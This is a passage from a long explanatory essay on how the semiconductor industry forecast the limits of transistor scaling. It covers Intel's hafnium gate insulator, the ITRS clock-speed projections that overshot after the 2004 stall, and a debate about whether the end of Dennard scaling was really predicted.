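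The Bell Laboratories estimate of 1.2 nanometres proved accurate. Intel's oxide reached that thickness, which is five atoms, and the company did not make it thinner in the next generation.

### A thicker film that works like a thin one

A gate controls the channel through its capacitance. For each unit of area this is

*C* = *kε*₀/*t*

where *t* is the thickness of the insulator, *ε*₀ is a constant of nature, and *k* is the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the material's own charges respond to a field. The gate's hold on the channel depends on *k* divided by *t*, whereas tunnelling depends mostly on *t*. An insulator with a higher *k* can therefore be thicker and leak less without weakening the gate.

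Silicon dioxide has a *k* of about 4. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* reports an estimate that the film in Intel's new transistors, probably a derivative of hafnium oxide, had a *k* six to eight times as high. If it was six times as high, or 24, a 7.2-nanometre hafnium film has the same *k*/*t* as a 1.2-nanometre layer of silicon dioxide.

Engineers describe such films by their equivalent oxide thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance. Intel's first commercial version had an equivalent oxide thickness of 1.0 nanometre, according to Semiconductor Digest. A 3.5-nanometre stack, with 3 nanometres of the hafnium film on top of 0.5 nanometres of ordinary oxide, would give that value, since 3/6 + 0.5 = 1.0.

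A film this thick would hardly leak if λ were the same in both materials, but insulators with a high *k* tend to have lower energy barriers, so the electron's wave reaches further into them. The Bell Laboratories team had warned of this in 1999. Intel also used part of the improvement to make the equivalent thickness smaller. Bohr and colleagues put the final reduction in gate leakage at more than tenfold.

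### The search from the mid-1990s to 2007

Intel and other large chip makers saw by the mid-1990s that silicon dioxide would soon be too thin, and they started research programmes to replace it. In 1998 Thompson and colleagues cited an industry roadmap that called for a new insulator between 2002 and 2005. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor roadmap, the industry's shared table of targets, said one might be needed by around 2005. It set the equivalent oxide thickness for that year at 0.8 to 1.3 nanometres, down from 1.0 to 1.5 in the 1999 edition. Semiconductor Digest notes that the tables listed no known solution from 2005 onwards. In *Future IC fabrication rests on solutions to circuit and device scaling issues*, Zeitzoff, Murto and Huff expected the new insulator to appear first in low-power chips, where leakage matters most, and soon afterwards in fast ones.

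The forecasters knew they needed a material with a higher *k*, but not which one. Thompson and colleagues listed four candidates, none of which contained hafnium. They thought nearly all of them would need a thin layer of silicon dioxide underneath, which would cancel much of the gain, and a metal gate instead of the usual silicon one. They considered a metal gate unsuitable for small CMOS transistors because using one metal, such as tungsten, for both kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit would weaken the gate's control of short channels.

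Bohr and colleagues write that Intel's team next tested at least eight materials by building simple capacitors and charging them repeatedly. For two years every material did badly, because charge got stuck in the film and the capacitor behaved differently from one cycle to the next. The cause was the method of making the films, which left tiny gaps and pockets. A newer technique, atomic layer deposition, builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and it made the hafnium and zirconium films much more stable.

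The first transistors made from these films were slow and took too much voltage to turn on. The charges that give the film its high *k* also vibrate, which scattered the electrons in the channel. Simulations suggested that a metal gate would screen the channel from these vibrations, because metal has hundreds of times more free electrons than the silicon used for gates. Intel dealt with the problem of short channels by using two metals, one for each kind of transistor, and kept their composition secret.

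Intel had good transistors by mid-2003 but still had to decide how to manufacture them, because many metals could not withstand the heat needed to finish a transistor. The metal could be deposited after the heating, but many of Intel's competitors thought this was too big a change. Intel committed to that method in late 2004, produced working processors in January 2007, and began volume production later that year.

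Someone in 1998 who understood tunnelling perfectly could easily have predicted that silicon dioxide would stop getting thinner in the early 2000s, but not whether a replacement would work. The replacement took about ten years to develop, depended on a deposition technique that no manufacturer had used for processors, and arrived about two years after the roadmap's date.

### Which premises failed

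Where these forecasts failed, the error was in their assumptions about engineering rather than in the physics. Wallmark and Marcus were mistaken about the tools and circuits that later engineers would use. The 1998 limit depended on designers not tolerating more leakage. The 1.2-nanometre limit was correct for silicon dioxide, but it applied to transistors in general only if they kept using that material.

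*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review in *Nature*, gives another example from the printing of chips. Manufacturers print patterns with light, and a lens cannot focus light to an arbitrarily small spot. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and the best optics, the smallest feature should be about 193/2.8, or 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used this light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations. They calculated how the image would blur, then distorted the mask, the stencil for the pattern, so that the blurred image had the right shape. Markov argues that a realistic limit has to allow for future improvements in design.

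People who doubt predictions of the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, often cite this record. They argue that another prediction deserves little weight because experts have announced the end many times, and each time somebody found a way to continue. Schulz's *The end of the road for silicon?* appeared in *Nature* in 1999, and silicon chips now have several hundred times as many transistors as they did then. James Meindl, who had helped to derive the minimum supply voltage in 1972, told SpaceNews that the industry "has always needed clever inventions that couldn't be predicted".

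The argument is reasonable for somebody who knows only that an expert has raised a new alarm. It is weaker for somebody who knows the expert's reasons, and the record behind it is a little selective, because broken limits make better stories than limits that held. Keyes describes a limit that had held for almost three decades, which Edward Johnson derived early in the history of the transistor. Electrons in silicon have a maximum speed, and silicon can withstand an electric field only up to a certain strength, so a transistor's operating voltage multiplied by its highest frequency cannot exceed about 200 billion volts per second.

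Forecasts that rely on unknown inventions can also be wrong. Markov mentions a 2004 roadmap for quantum computing that forecast machines with 50 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, by 2012. He blames such optimism on people counting on solutions long before anyone had developed them.

### Whether the thermal limit was different

The limit on voltage is the best reply to the false-alarm argument because it comes from the thermal voltage, not from a choice of material or tool. No transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier against warm electrons can avoid it. The label "fundamental" proves little by itself, since Wallmark and Marcus called their limit absolute and Thompson and colleagues called theirs fundamental. A better test is to change the material and the design and see how far the limit moves.

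A better insulator or transistor shape can improve only one quantity in the formula for subthreshold leakage. This quantity, *m*, reflects how much of the gate voltage is lost before it reaches the barrier, and lies between 1 and about 1.3. For a given leakage, the threshold voltage is proportional to *m*, so lowering *m* from 1.3 to 1, its value in a perfect transistor, would reduce a threshold of 0.2 volts by 23%, to about 0.15. This reduction is available only once, whereas Dennard's rules require a reduction of about 30% in every generation. By comparison, replacing silicon dioxide raised *k* at least sixfold.

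Later chips support this. In 2007 the hafnium insulator removed most of the tunnelling leakage, and Intel could choose either 25% more current at the same subthreshold leakage or a fivefold cut in subthreshold leakage at the same current. Manufacturers then adopted transistors with the gate wrapped around a raised fin of silicon, which gives the gate better control. These were two of the largest changes to the transistor in 40 years, but they did not bring back the old rise in clock speeds. In 2014 Markov still found supply voltages stable at 0.5 to 2 volts.

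The same inventions did keep transistor counts rising. Any change that makes transistors smaller or cheaper helps sustain Moore's law, so the trend can continue even if almost any one source of improvement fails, but Dennard scaling needed the voltage to keep falling.

The thermal limit also depends on assumptions. The stopping point of about 1 volt applies only to fast chips, and Markov reports that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy if they can be slow. The limit also assumes that electrons climb over the barrier. Engineers have proposed transistors in which the gate instead controls tunnelling through it, and these could in principle switch off more sharply. According to Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor*, Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon argued that only this kind of change in the physics of how a transistor operates could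 decisively lower the voltage again.

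## Clock-speed forecasts from 1999 to 2007 and what happened

By the late 1990s, device physicists had published explanations of why the supply voltage of fast chips would settle at about 1 volt. Nearly all the clock-speed forecasts published over the next few years by Intel and in the semiconductor industry's roadmap were too high. In 2001 Intel expected processors to reach almost 20 GHz by about 2007, but by the end of 2007 it had sold none faster than 3.8 GHz.

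### Why clock speeds doubled with each generation

Borkar's *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999) compares Intel's processors since the 386 with Dennard's rules. Shekhar Borkar, the director of Intel's circuit research laboratory, found that clock frequency had doubled with each generation, although the rules give an increase of only 43%. He ruled out oversized transistors as the cause, because transistors had shrunk by about 30% per generation, as the rules prescribe. He attributed the extra speed to designers putting fewer logic gates in each clock cycle and using faster kinds of circuit.

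The doubling was therefore the product of two gains of about 1.4 times each, one from faster transistors and one from doing less work per clock cycle. The second gain had to run out eventually, regardless of leakage.

Engineers measure a clock cycle in inverter delays, each the time one inverter takes to switch four others like it. According to the industry roadmap's chapter on system drivers, a cycle lasted about 32 delays in the 180-nanometre generation and 24 to 26 in the next, at 130 nanometres. A clock pulse loses its shape if the cycle is shorter than 6 to 8 delays. If designers start at 32 delays and shorten the cycle by a factor of 1.4 per generation, they reach about 8 after four generations, or roughly ten years.

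Shorter cycles stop being worthwhile well before that. Each step in the processor ends in a flip-flop, a small circuit that holds the result for the next step and adds 2 to 3 inverter delays however little work the step does. Suppose an instruction needs 90 delays of logic and each flip-flop takes 3. A 12-delay cycle leaves 9 for logic, so the instruction takes 10 steps and 120 delays. An 8-delay cycle leaves only 5, so the instruction takes 18 steps and 144 delays. The clock runs 50% faster, but each instruction takes 20% longer to finish, and the chip must power almost twice as many flip-flops at every tick.

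Someone who knew nothing about leakage could thus have predicted in 1999 that, within about ten years, clock speed would increase by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of doubling, but predicting that it would nearly stop increasing required an argument about power.

Borkar supplied much of that argument. He assumed that with each generation the frequency would double, the supply voltage would fall by 30%, the capacitance switched per unit of area would grow by 30% to 35%, and the chip's area would grow by 25%. Together, these changes raise power about 1.6-fold per generation. Borkar calculated that a processor's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or to 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. These figures left out leakage, which he expected to grow about fivefold per generation. He concluded that power would be the main limit on performance if the trends continued.

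He did not conclude that clock speeds would stop rising. He proposed keeping chips small, since a chip 15 millimetres on a side would stay at around 100 watts, and continuing to lower both the supply and the threshold voltage. He identified the right obstacle five years early, but his solution required voltages to keep falling, and they soon stopped.

### Intel's forecasts of 20 GHz

Pat Gelsinger, Intel's head of architecture, made the same warning public in February 2001. He said that chips designed along existing lines would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). One of his remedies was to put several cores on one chip, as IBM and Sun Microsystems were already doing. In the accompanying conference paper, *Microprocessors for the New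 Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), he expected Moore's law to hold for another decade but listed "fundamental power limitations" among the obstacles to turning extra transistors into faster processors.

Gelsinger forecast what would happen if the industry did not change course, but the industry changed course in one of the ways he had suggested.

Four months later Intel (2001) announced that its researchers had built transistors with features 20 nanometres across. It said these would lead to processors with a billion transistors, running at close to 20 GHz on less than 1 volt, in about 2007. Intel's fastest processor at the time ran at less than 2 GHz, so the forecast required at least a tenfold increase in six years. That is faster than doubling every two years, and it assumed that both gains behind the historical trend would continue without slowing.

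Intel's forecast of transistor numbers came true early, when it launched a server processor with 1.7 billion transistors in 2006, but its forecast of clock speed was too high by a factor of five. Intel had based both forecasts on the same research. The number of transistors depended mainly on making them smaller, while clock speed also depended on removing heat.

In November 2001 Intel named power consumption and heat as limits on further progress, and said that current leaking through transistors would make existing designs unworkable in future processors. It proposed a new transistor structure called the TeraHertz to address these problems. Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) gave the goal as processors running at 20 to 25 GHz by 2007.

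Intel engineers set out the technical case in *Life Is CMOS* (Sery, Borkar and De), presented at a chip-design conference in June 2002. The paper reported that transistors with gates 15 to 30 nanometres long could switch at rates "well beyond a terahertz", or a trillion times a second, on less than 1 volt. A 20-GHz clock cycle lasts 50 trillionths of a second, long enough for such a transistor to switch about 50 times in succession, so 20 GHz was a reasonable target as far as switching speed was concerned.

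In the same paper, Sery and colleagues described why the target was out of reach. They found that subthreshold leakage was growing about fivefold per generation, so the threshold voltage could not keep falling. Supply voltages were therefore falling more slowly, which drove up power density. A hundred million transistors packed together would overheat if each switched a trillion times a second, a rate that a single transistor can sustain.

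### Tejas and the turn to several cores

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its latest Pentium 4 design, and brought forward its plans for dual-core processors. It gave up on a 4-GHz Pentium 4 that October and began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005.

According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021), running processors reliably at higher frequencies took disproportionately more power, and removing the resulting heat would have required expensive cooling. The designs that followed had lower clock speeds, as engineers concentrated on completing more instructions per clock cycle. For many years afterwards, Intel's fastest processors ran at no more than 4 GHz. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with a mainframe processor that had advanced cooling, but its next mainframe processors were slower.

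### The roadmap's clock speeds, edition by edition

Intel's forecasts came from one company with products to sell. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looks 15 years ahead, had a much broader base, with 839 experts from five regions of the world working on the 2001 edition.

The editors coloured a target red if nobody knew how to manufacture a chip that met it. In the 1999 edition, the red cells lined up at the generation with 100-nanometre features, planned for 2005, and the editors called this the "Red Brick Wall". The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) warned that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003.

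The date moved because the industry was ahead of schedule. Semiconductor Digest reports that manufacturers had reached the 130-nanometre generation a year early and expected to reach 100 nanometres two years early. The obstacles were still at the same feature size, but chip makers were approaching it faster.

The year 2003 was nearly right as the date when clock speeds would stop rising. But the editors presented the wall as a possible end to the shrinking of transistors, which continued. They also did not apply the warning to their own clock-speed figures, which they raised in the same edition.

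The table gives projected clock speeds in gigahertz. The last row shows the highest standard speed of any Intel processor up to each year, excluding the short bursts of extra speed that newer chips allow.

| Roadmap edition | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4.2 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| 2003 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 |
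| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Actual | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The 1999 figure comes from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). It was the oldest forecast for 2005 and the most accurate, at 9% too high. By 2001 processors were already reaching the speed that the 1999 edition had forecast for that year, and the new edition projected growth of 32% a year up to 2005. That projection was close in 2003, when it predicted 3.1 GHz and Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.2 GHz, but it was more than a third too high by 2005. The most recent data had made the forecast worse, because clock speeds rose especially fast just before they stalled.

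Slides by Kahng (2002) on the roadmap's model of clock speeds include a much lower forecast, a scenario "without innovation" from the roadmap's 2000 update. In it, clock speed starts at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubles every four years until 2005, then every six years. This gives 1.7 GHz in 2005, less than half the real figure, and 4.8 GHz in 2014, when the fastest Intel chip ran at 4 GHz. The scenario came close in 2014 largely by luck, because its growth was much too slow before 2005 and much too fast afterwards.

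### A voltage that changed and a clock speed that did not

The most revealing change was that *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2003) forecast a slower fall in voltage than the 2001 edition had. The 2001 edition forecast that fast processors would run on 0.6 volts in 2010. The 2003 edition raised this to 1 volt, which was much closer to what happened, and postponed the arrival of 0.5 volts from 2013 to some time after 2018.

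In the same edition they raised the clock speed for 2010 from 11.5 to 15.1 GHz but left that year's maximum power at 218 watts. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 to 1 volt multiplies it by 2.8. The higher clock speed multiplies it by another 1.3. Together, the two revisions make a chip with the same capacitance use 3.6 times as much power.

Separate working groups supplied different rows of the roadmap. The central tables were partly meant to expose inconsistencies between the groups, but the editors missed this one. They had the right voltage, a reasonable limit on power and the formula that relates both to clock speed, so they could have found the error with simple arithmetic.

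By the time the next full edition came out, Intel had cancelled Tejas, and its fastest chip had been stuck at 3.8 GHz for about a year. *Executive Summary* (ITRS, 2005) still gives the same clock speeds as the 2003 edition for every year that both cover. Its table begins with 5.2 GHz for 2005, a speed no Intel chip had come near, and ends with 73 GHz for 2020.

According to a note under the table, the editors assumed that from 2007 onwards a clock cycle would stay at 12 inverter delays. They had understood that instructions could not be divided into ever smaller steps, so they removed that half of the historical trend. For the other half, they assumed that transistor delay would fall by 14.7% a year. Each year's delays would be 0.853 times the previous year's, so chips could run 1/0.853, or 1.172, times as fast, and clock speeds would grow by about 17% a year. The calculation is correct for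 transistors, but it leaves out power.

Other engineers were including power in their forecasts at the time. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that voltages had stopped falling, so designers who doubled the number of gates on a chip would have to run them more slowly or leave them idle more often. They concluded that performance would grow more slowly and that further gains would come from running tasks in parallel and from specialised circuits.

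### The correction of 2007

The roadmap's forecast finally changed in *Executive Summary* (ITRS, 2007). The editors halved the forecast clock speed for 2007 from 9.3 to 4.7 GHz and cut the growth rate from 17% to about 8% a year. They still expected transistors to speed up by 17% a year. In a note, they attributed the lower rate to the recent slowdown and the need to keep chips within 200 watts.

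Since 2001, the roadmap's chapter on system drivers had listed reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation, such as the minimum workable length of a clock pulse and the time lost in flip-flops. The 2005 list mentioned heat only as an argument against dividing instructions into very many steps. In 2007, eight years after Borkar had called power the main limit, the editors added a limit on a chip's total power. By then, manufacturers had already settled on a maximum of about 120 watts.

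Even the corrected forecast was far too high. It reached 14.3 GHz in 2022, while the fastest desktop processor of 2024 had a top speed of 6.2 GHz. The editors had finally made their forecast consistent, but it relied on a fall in supply voltage that did not happen. The 2007 tables showed the voltage of fast processors falling from 1.1 volts in 2007 to 0.65 in 2022. At the same capacitance, this would have cut the energy of each switching event to about 35% of its 2007 value. Clock speed was forecast to triple over the same period, so power would have stayed roughly level.

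The 2011 edition, published four years and two editions after the 2007 one, lowered the forecast growth rate again, to about 4% a year. This was the first forecast to come close to the actual rate, which has averaged about 2.5% since 2004.

### How much processor performance slowed

Users care about how quickly programs run, and clock speed is only part of that. Flamm measured the change in processor performance with the SPEC tests, standard programs that manufacturers use to compare processors. The tests changed in 2000 and 2006, and scores from different versions are not comparable, so Flamm calculated the growth in scores separately for each version. The table gives the yearly improvement of Intel's desktop processors. Integer programs do tasks such as compressing video or searching gene sequences, while floating-point programs do heavy numerical work such as predicting the weather.

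| Period | One integer program | One floating-point program | Several copies of an integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% |

The rates for 2013 to 2016 are almost the same as those in the last row. Performance grows nearly a hundredfold in ten years at 58% a year, but less than fivefold at 17%. The National Research Council's 2011 report on computing performance also covers the slowdown after 2004.

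Performance growth dropped by almost half in the early 2000s, while clock speeds were still climbing. Someone tracking only clock speed would have dated the slowdown several years later than someone timing real programs.

The last column is a rough test of how well extra cores made up for stalled clock speeds. Separate copies of a program are the easiest work to divide among cores because they do not need to communicate. Even so, improvement on this test fell from 62% to 25% a year. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers can choose how many copies to run.

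Most programs are harder to divide. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer design, gives the speed-up from *n* cores when a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of a program can run in parallel, four cores make it about 3.1 times as fast and sixteen cores 6.4 times. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% runs on one core. Programmers also have to rewrite software to use several cores, whereas a faster clock sped up existing programs unchanged.

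Power also limits the use of extra cores. Transistors have kept shrinking faster than their power use has fallen, so a chip with many cores can overheat if all of them run at full speed. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 designers would have to keep up to half of a chip switched off at any moment, and notes that desktop processors already lower their clock speed or idle some cores when a program tries to use them all.

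## Whether the end of Dennard scaling was really predicted

Dennard's team described the leakage problem thirty years before clock speeds stalled, yet the industry's roadmap was still projecting much faster clocks after the stall had begun. People have since disagreed about whether anyone really predicted the stall. The dispute began with *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an essay on forecasting by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. He used the stall as an example of how understanding a mechanism can give better forecasts than extending a trend.

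### Inside and outside views

Muehlhauser compares two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes an inside view reasons from a detailed picture of how something works. One who takes an outside view ignores the details and assumes that it will behave as similar things have. For example, someone planning a project might add up the time each step needs and get six weeks, or notice that similar projects have taken three months and expect the same.

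His outside view of clock speeds was that the trend had lasted for decades and survived several changes in computer design, so it would probably survive the next one. His inside view was that engineers had raised the number of computations per second faster than they had cut the energy each one used, so heat would stop the trend around 2005. He added that the trend did break in 2004 for this reason.

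He concluded that an outside view works best when there are many cases with similar causes, as when somebody planning to write a textbook can look at earlier ones. An inside view works best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases to compare. He generally advised combining several outside views, then adjusting the result if a specific fact calls for it. For example, a diner might choose a restaurant from its reviews and a friend's recommendation. But if the diner has just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, that fact matters more than the reviews.

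Muehlhauser wrote both clock-speed forecasts as illustrations in 2013, when he already knew the outcome. His evidence for the cause of the break was the National Research Council's 2011 report. The example shows that someone could have reasoned this way before 2004, but not that anyone did.

### The charge of hindsight

A software developer who had watched clock speeds stall raised this objection in the comments under the essay. The developer suspected hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, and argued that the stall should count as a success for the inside view only if nearly all the experts who reasoned from the mechanism had predicted it and had not made the same prediction earlier and been wrong.

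The first condition prevents people from picking out a lucky guess afterwards. Suppose ten experts guess independently, and each has a one in ten chance of naming the right year. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so finding one correct forecast proves little. The second condition excludes people who predict the end every year until it comes.

The stall fails the first condition, since Intel's researchers and the roadmap's hundreds of experts expected much faster clocks. But a forecasting method can be useful without near-unanimity if the people who use it do better on average than those who don't. That comparison is hard to make here because many people belonged to both groups. Sery and colleagues at Intel, for example, argued both for and against 20 GHz in a single paper.

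The second condition fails too, because IBM had acted on an expected heat limit long before. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's attempt to build a computer from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when they are extremely cold. The project began in 1964 and cost about $300 million. In 1980 IBM's Wilhelm Anacker estimated that a mainframe performing 250 million instructions a second would give off about 20 kilowatts if it used the best semiconductor circuits of the time. Nobody could remove that much heat from such tightly packed circuits, whereas a superconducting machine would give off less than 10 watts. IBM abandoned the project in 1983, and semiconductors kept improving.

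This may not have been the same prediction. Anacker's estimate applied to the circuits of 1980, before CMOS relieved the heat problem. By the mid-1990s CMOS chips were running hot too. In 1995 Jan Rabaey wrote in his textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* that power was becoming the main concern again and that this time no new technology seemed ready to help. A forecaster who only counted false alarms would have missed this difference.

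### What the inquiry found

Muehlhauser replied that early editions of the roadmap had warned of the slowdown, and he had a researcher look into it. The researcher read the editions from 2001 on, Dennard's 1974 paper, the 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, textbooks and trade articles, and wrote to people in the industry. Muehlhauser's team also tried to buy the 1994, 1997 and 1999 editions, but nobody answered their order.

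The researcher found that engineers had described three kinds of leakage well before any of them became critical: subthreshold leakage, gate-oxide tunnelling, and junction leakage, which flows from the source and drain into the silicon beneath them. The researcher also judged the engineers' rough dates quite accurate. The roadmap and other sources warned that progress might stop between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who predicted that it would.

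The dates are weaker evidence of a prediction than they look. Davari and colleagues gave 2004, which was also the last year in their guidelines. They may have calculated that trouble would start then, or they may simply not have covered later years. The roadmap's warning was about shrinking transistors, not clock speeds.

The researcher was puzzled that the roadmap's editors did not add a limit on total power until 2007, and asked industry insiders whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the stall or had just set ambitious targets. Most replied with technical details about leakage. Only Dennard addressed the question. He would not say how much had been wishful thinking, but he wrote that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" and that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

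Muehlhauser paused the project before the researcher could follow up on these replies, so the search was far from complete. But the warnings from Borkar and Gelsinger fit the search's main finding, since both also suggested ways to avoid the problem.

### Warnings, targets and forecasts

A warning that progress might stop is compatible with either outcome, so nobody can score it unless it comes with a probability. Suppose that in 2001 one forecaster gave a 5% chance of a stall in clock speeds by 2007 and another gave 40%. Under logarithmic loss, which is also used for language models, the first forecaster's loss after the stall is 3.0 and the second's is 0.9. If clock speeds had kept rising, the losses would have been 0.05 and 0.5. The second forecaster did much better, even though both thought a stall less likely than not. Some of the engineers who warned of a stall may have held a view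 like the second forecaster's, but they did not put numbers on it.

Targets cause a different problem. The roadmap's editors described their figures as targets, and a company can sensibly aim for something it doubts it will reach. Dennard's remark about Texas Instruments suggests why. Suppose a chip maker that prepares for faster clocks loses $1 billion if they stall, while one that does not prepare loses $5 billion if they keep rising. If *p* is the chance that they keep rising, preparing is the better choice when

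(1 − *p*) × 1 < *p* × 5

which is true whenever *p* is above one in six. A company could therefore be fairly sure that clock speeds would stall and still plan for them to rise.

This is a fair defence of high targets, but not of targets that contradict each other, as the roadmap's figures for voltage, power and clock speed did in 2003. Readers also used the figures as forecasts. In the interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Muehlhauser repeated that the industry had anticipated the power problem many years in advance. DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who had worked on the roadmap since 2005, replied by citing the roadmap's clock-speed projections. He found that the projections for the years around 2014 were about seven times too high in the 2003 and 2005 editions and about two times too high in the 2007 edition. He argued that if the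 roadmap represented the industry, the industry had been telling its customers to expect faster clocks.

The two men also disagreed about who ended the trend. Muehlhauser understood that manufacturers had switched to several cores because it was the quickest way to keep improving their chips. DeBenedictis thought customers led the change by insisting on less than 200 watts per chip, even if that made programming harder. He accepted that both accounts could be true, since a record full of changing projections supports more than one story. The disagreement matters for forecasting because the physics gives only the power a chip needs at each clock speed, and a forecaster also has to predict how much power people will accept.

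### The speed of light

Another software developer replied to the charge of hindsight by saying that the stall had been obvious in advance, at least among the developer's own colleagues. They had expected clock speeds to hit a wall somewhere below 10 GHz, after which computers would improve by doing more things at once. Their reason was the speed of light. In one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, light travels

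300,000,000 metres per second / 2,000,000,000 cycles per second = 0.15 metres

or 15 centimetres. Electrical signals are slower than light, follow winding paths and pass through many transistors on the way. The developer concluded that a chip one or two centimetres across could not run faster than a few gigahertz.

This forecast correctly predicted that clock speeds would stall and that computing would turn parallel, although the developer described it years later and its range was wide. But the speed of light did not cause the stall. Designers can let a signal take several cycles to cross the chip. If distance had been the limit, smaller cores would have allowed faster clocks. Halving a core's area makes its sides 0.7 times as long, which should permit a clock 1.4 times as fast. Manufacturers went on to fit dozens of smaller cores on a chip, but clock speeds barely rose. Better cooling would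 not have helped with a distance limit, but IBM used it to reach 5.5 GHz.

A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the cause. The leakage theory and the speed-of-light theory both implied that clock speeds would stall, so the stall counts against people who expected the trend to continue but doesn't show which theory was right. If leakage was the cause, supply voltages should also have settled near 1 volt, and chips should have reached the limits of affordable cooling while transistor counts kept rising. All of this happened, and engineers could see the voltage levelling off before clock speeds did. The voltage helps to distinguish the two theories because the speed of light has no bearing on it.

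The mistake would also have led to bad advice. The developer thought cores a micrometre across could run enormously faster, but an engineer who blamed heat would have looked for ways to use less energy per operation.

### Explaining an event and predicting it

Heat explains the stall so well that it may suggest anyone who understood heat could have predicted it. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defended a general version of this idea in 1948, which philosophers call the symmetry thesis. It holds that an explanation of an event is adequate only if the same laws and facts, known in time, could have been used to predict it. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* gives the example of a cannonball. Newton's laws and the conditions of firing explain its path afterwards, and the same calculation predicts it beforehand.

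Michael Scriven objected that people can often explain events they could not have predicted. Only syphilis causes paresis, a disease of the brain, so a doctor can explain a case of paresis by an earlier syphilis infection. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the doctor could not have predicted it. Scriven also imagined a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Investigators can identify fatigue as the cause by ruling out an excessive load and outside damage, but their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough is that the bridge fell.

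Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning a lottery. He argued that someone who had known how severe the bridge's fatigue was could have predicted its collapse. He conceded that an event is sometimes the only evidence for part of its own explanation.

The stall in clock speeds resembles the bridge. In 1999 engineers knew the thermal voltage, how leakage grows and the formula for power. They did not know exactly how much heat buyers would tolerate or whether someone would invent a better switch, and the clearest evidence on both points came from the stall.

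Hempel also noted that even astronomers need assumptions about the future. To predict where Mars will be, they have to assume that no unexpected comet will hit it first. Similarly, anyone who predicted a stall had to assume that no invention would let voltages keep falling. That assumption was riskier, because comets seldom knock planets off course, while inventions had gotten the semiconductor industry past obstacles several times.

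Most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas does not want to revive it, but argues that a good scientific explanation should help people make new, testable predictions. Fitting an explanation to known evidence, which philosophers call accommodation, is a weaker achievement. Muehlhauser's clock-speed example is a case of accommodation.

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward offers a more practical way to judge a regularity. He argues that a generalisation can explain something if it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes, a property he calls invariance. Invariance comes in degrees, so a forecaster can ask under which changes a regularity would still hold.

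The trend in clock speeds had continued through several changes in computer design, as Muehlhauser notes in his outside view, and through more than a decade of constant supply voltage, because chips could still run hotter. But nobody had tested it with voltage and power both close to their limits. The link between threshold voltage and leakage is much more robust, since it holds across changes in a transistor's size, material and shape. A forecaster in 2000 had good reason to trust it more than the trend.

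### Failures that science foresees

The historian Edward Constant studied cases in which engineers look for a replacement for a technology that still works well. He called the reason a presumptive anomaly, which occurs when science indicates that the existing technology will fail under some future condition or that a very different one will do much better. De Liso and colleagues recount his main example, the turbojet. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, piston engines became ten times as powerful and propeller aircraft doubled their speed from 200 to 400 miles an hour. But aerodynamics specialists had concluded that propellers would stop working properly near the speed of sound, about 770 miles an hour. Engineers developed the jet engine because of this warning, although aircraft were then flying at no more than half that speed.

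Dennard's 1974 remarks on leakage and Anacker's estimate of the heat from a mainframe each describe a presumptive anomaly. Such a warning can justify research without giving a date, but a company that acts on it too early may waste a lot of money. De Liso and colleagues suggest that IBM was about 35 years too early.

A warning about a limit can also prompt people to find a way around it. De Liso and colleagues describe the sailing-ship effect, in which the threat of a new technology spurs people to improve the old one, and ask whether IBM's project had this effect on semiconductors. Similarly, warnings about thin gate oxides prompted the research that led to a new insulator. Some predictions of a limit were therefore useful even though they failed, because engineers acted on them.

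### Four requirements for forecasting a break

A forecast that a trend will break needs four things:

1. a quantity that does not scale along with everything else;
2. a point, which somebody can calculate, where that quantity stops the trend;
3. grounds for thinking that no way round it will arrive first;
4. a date.

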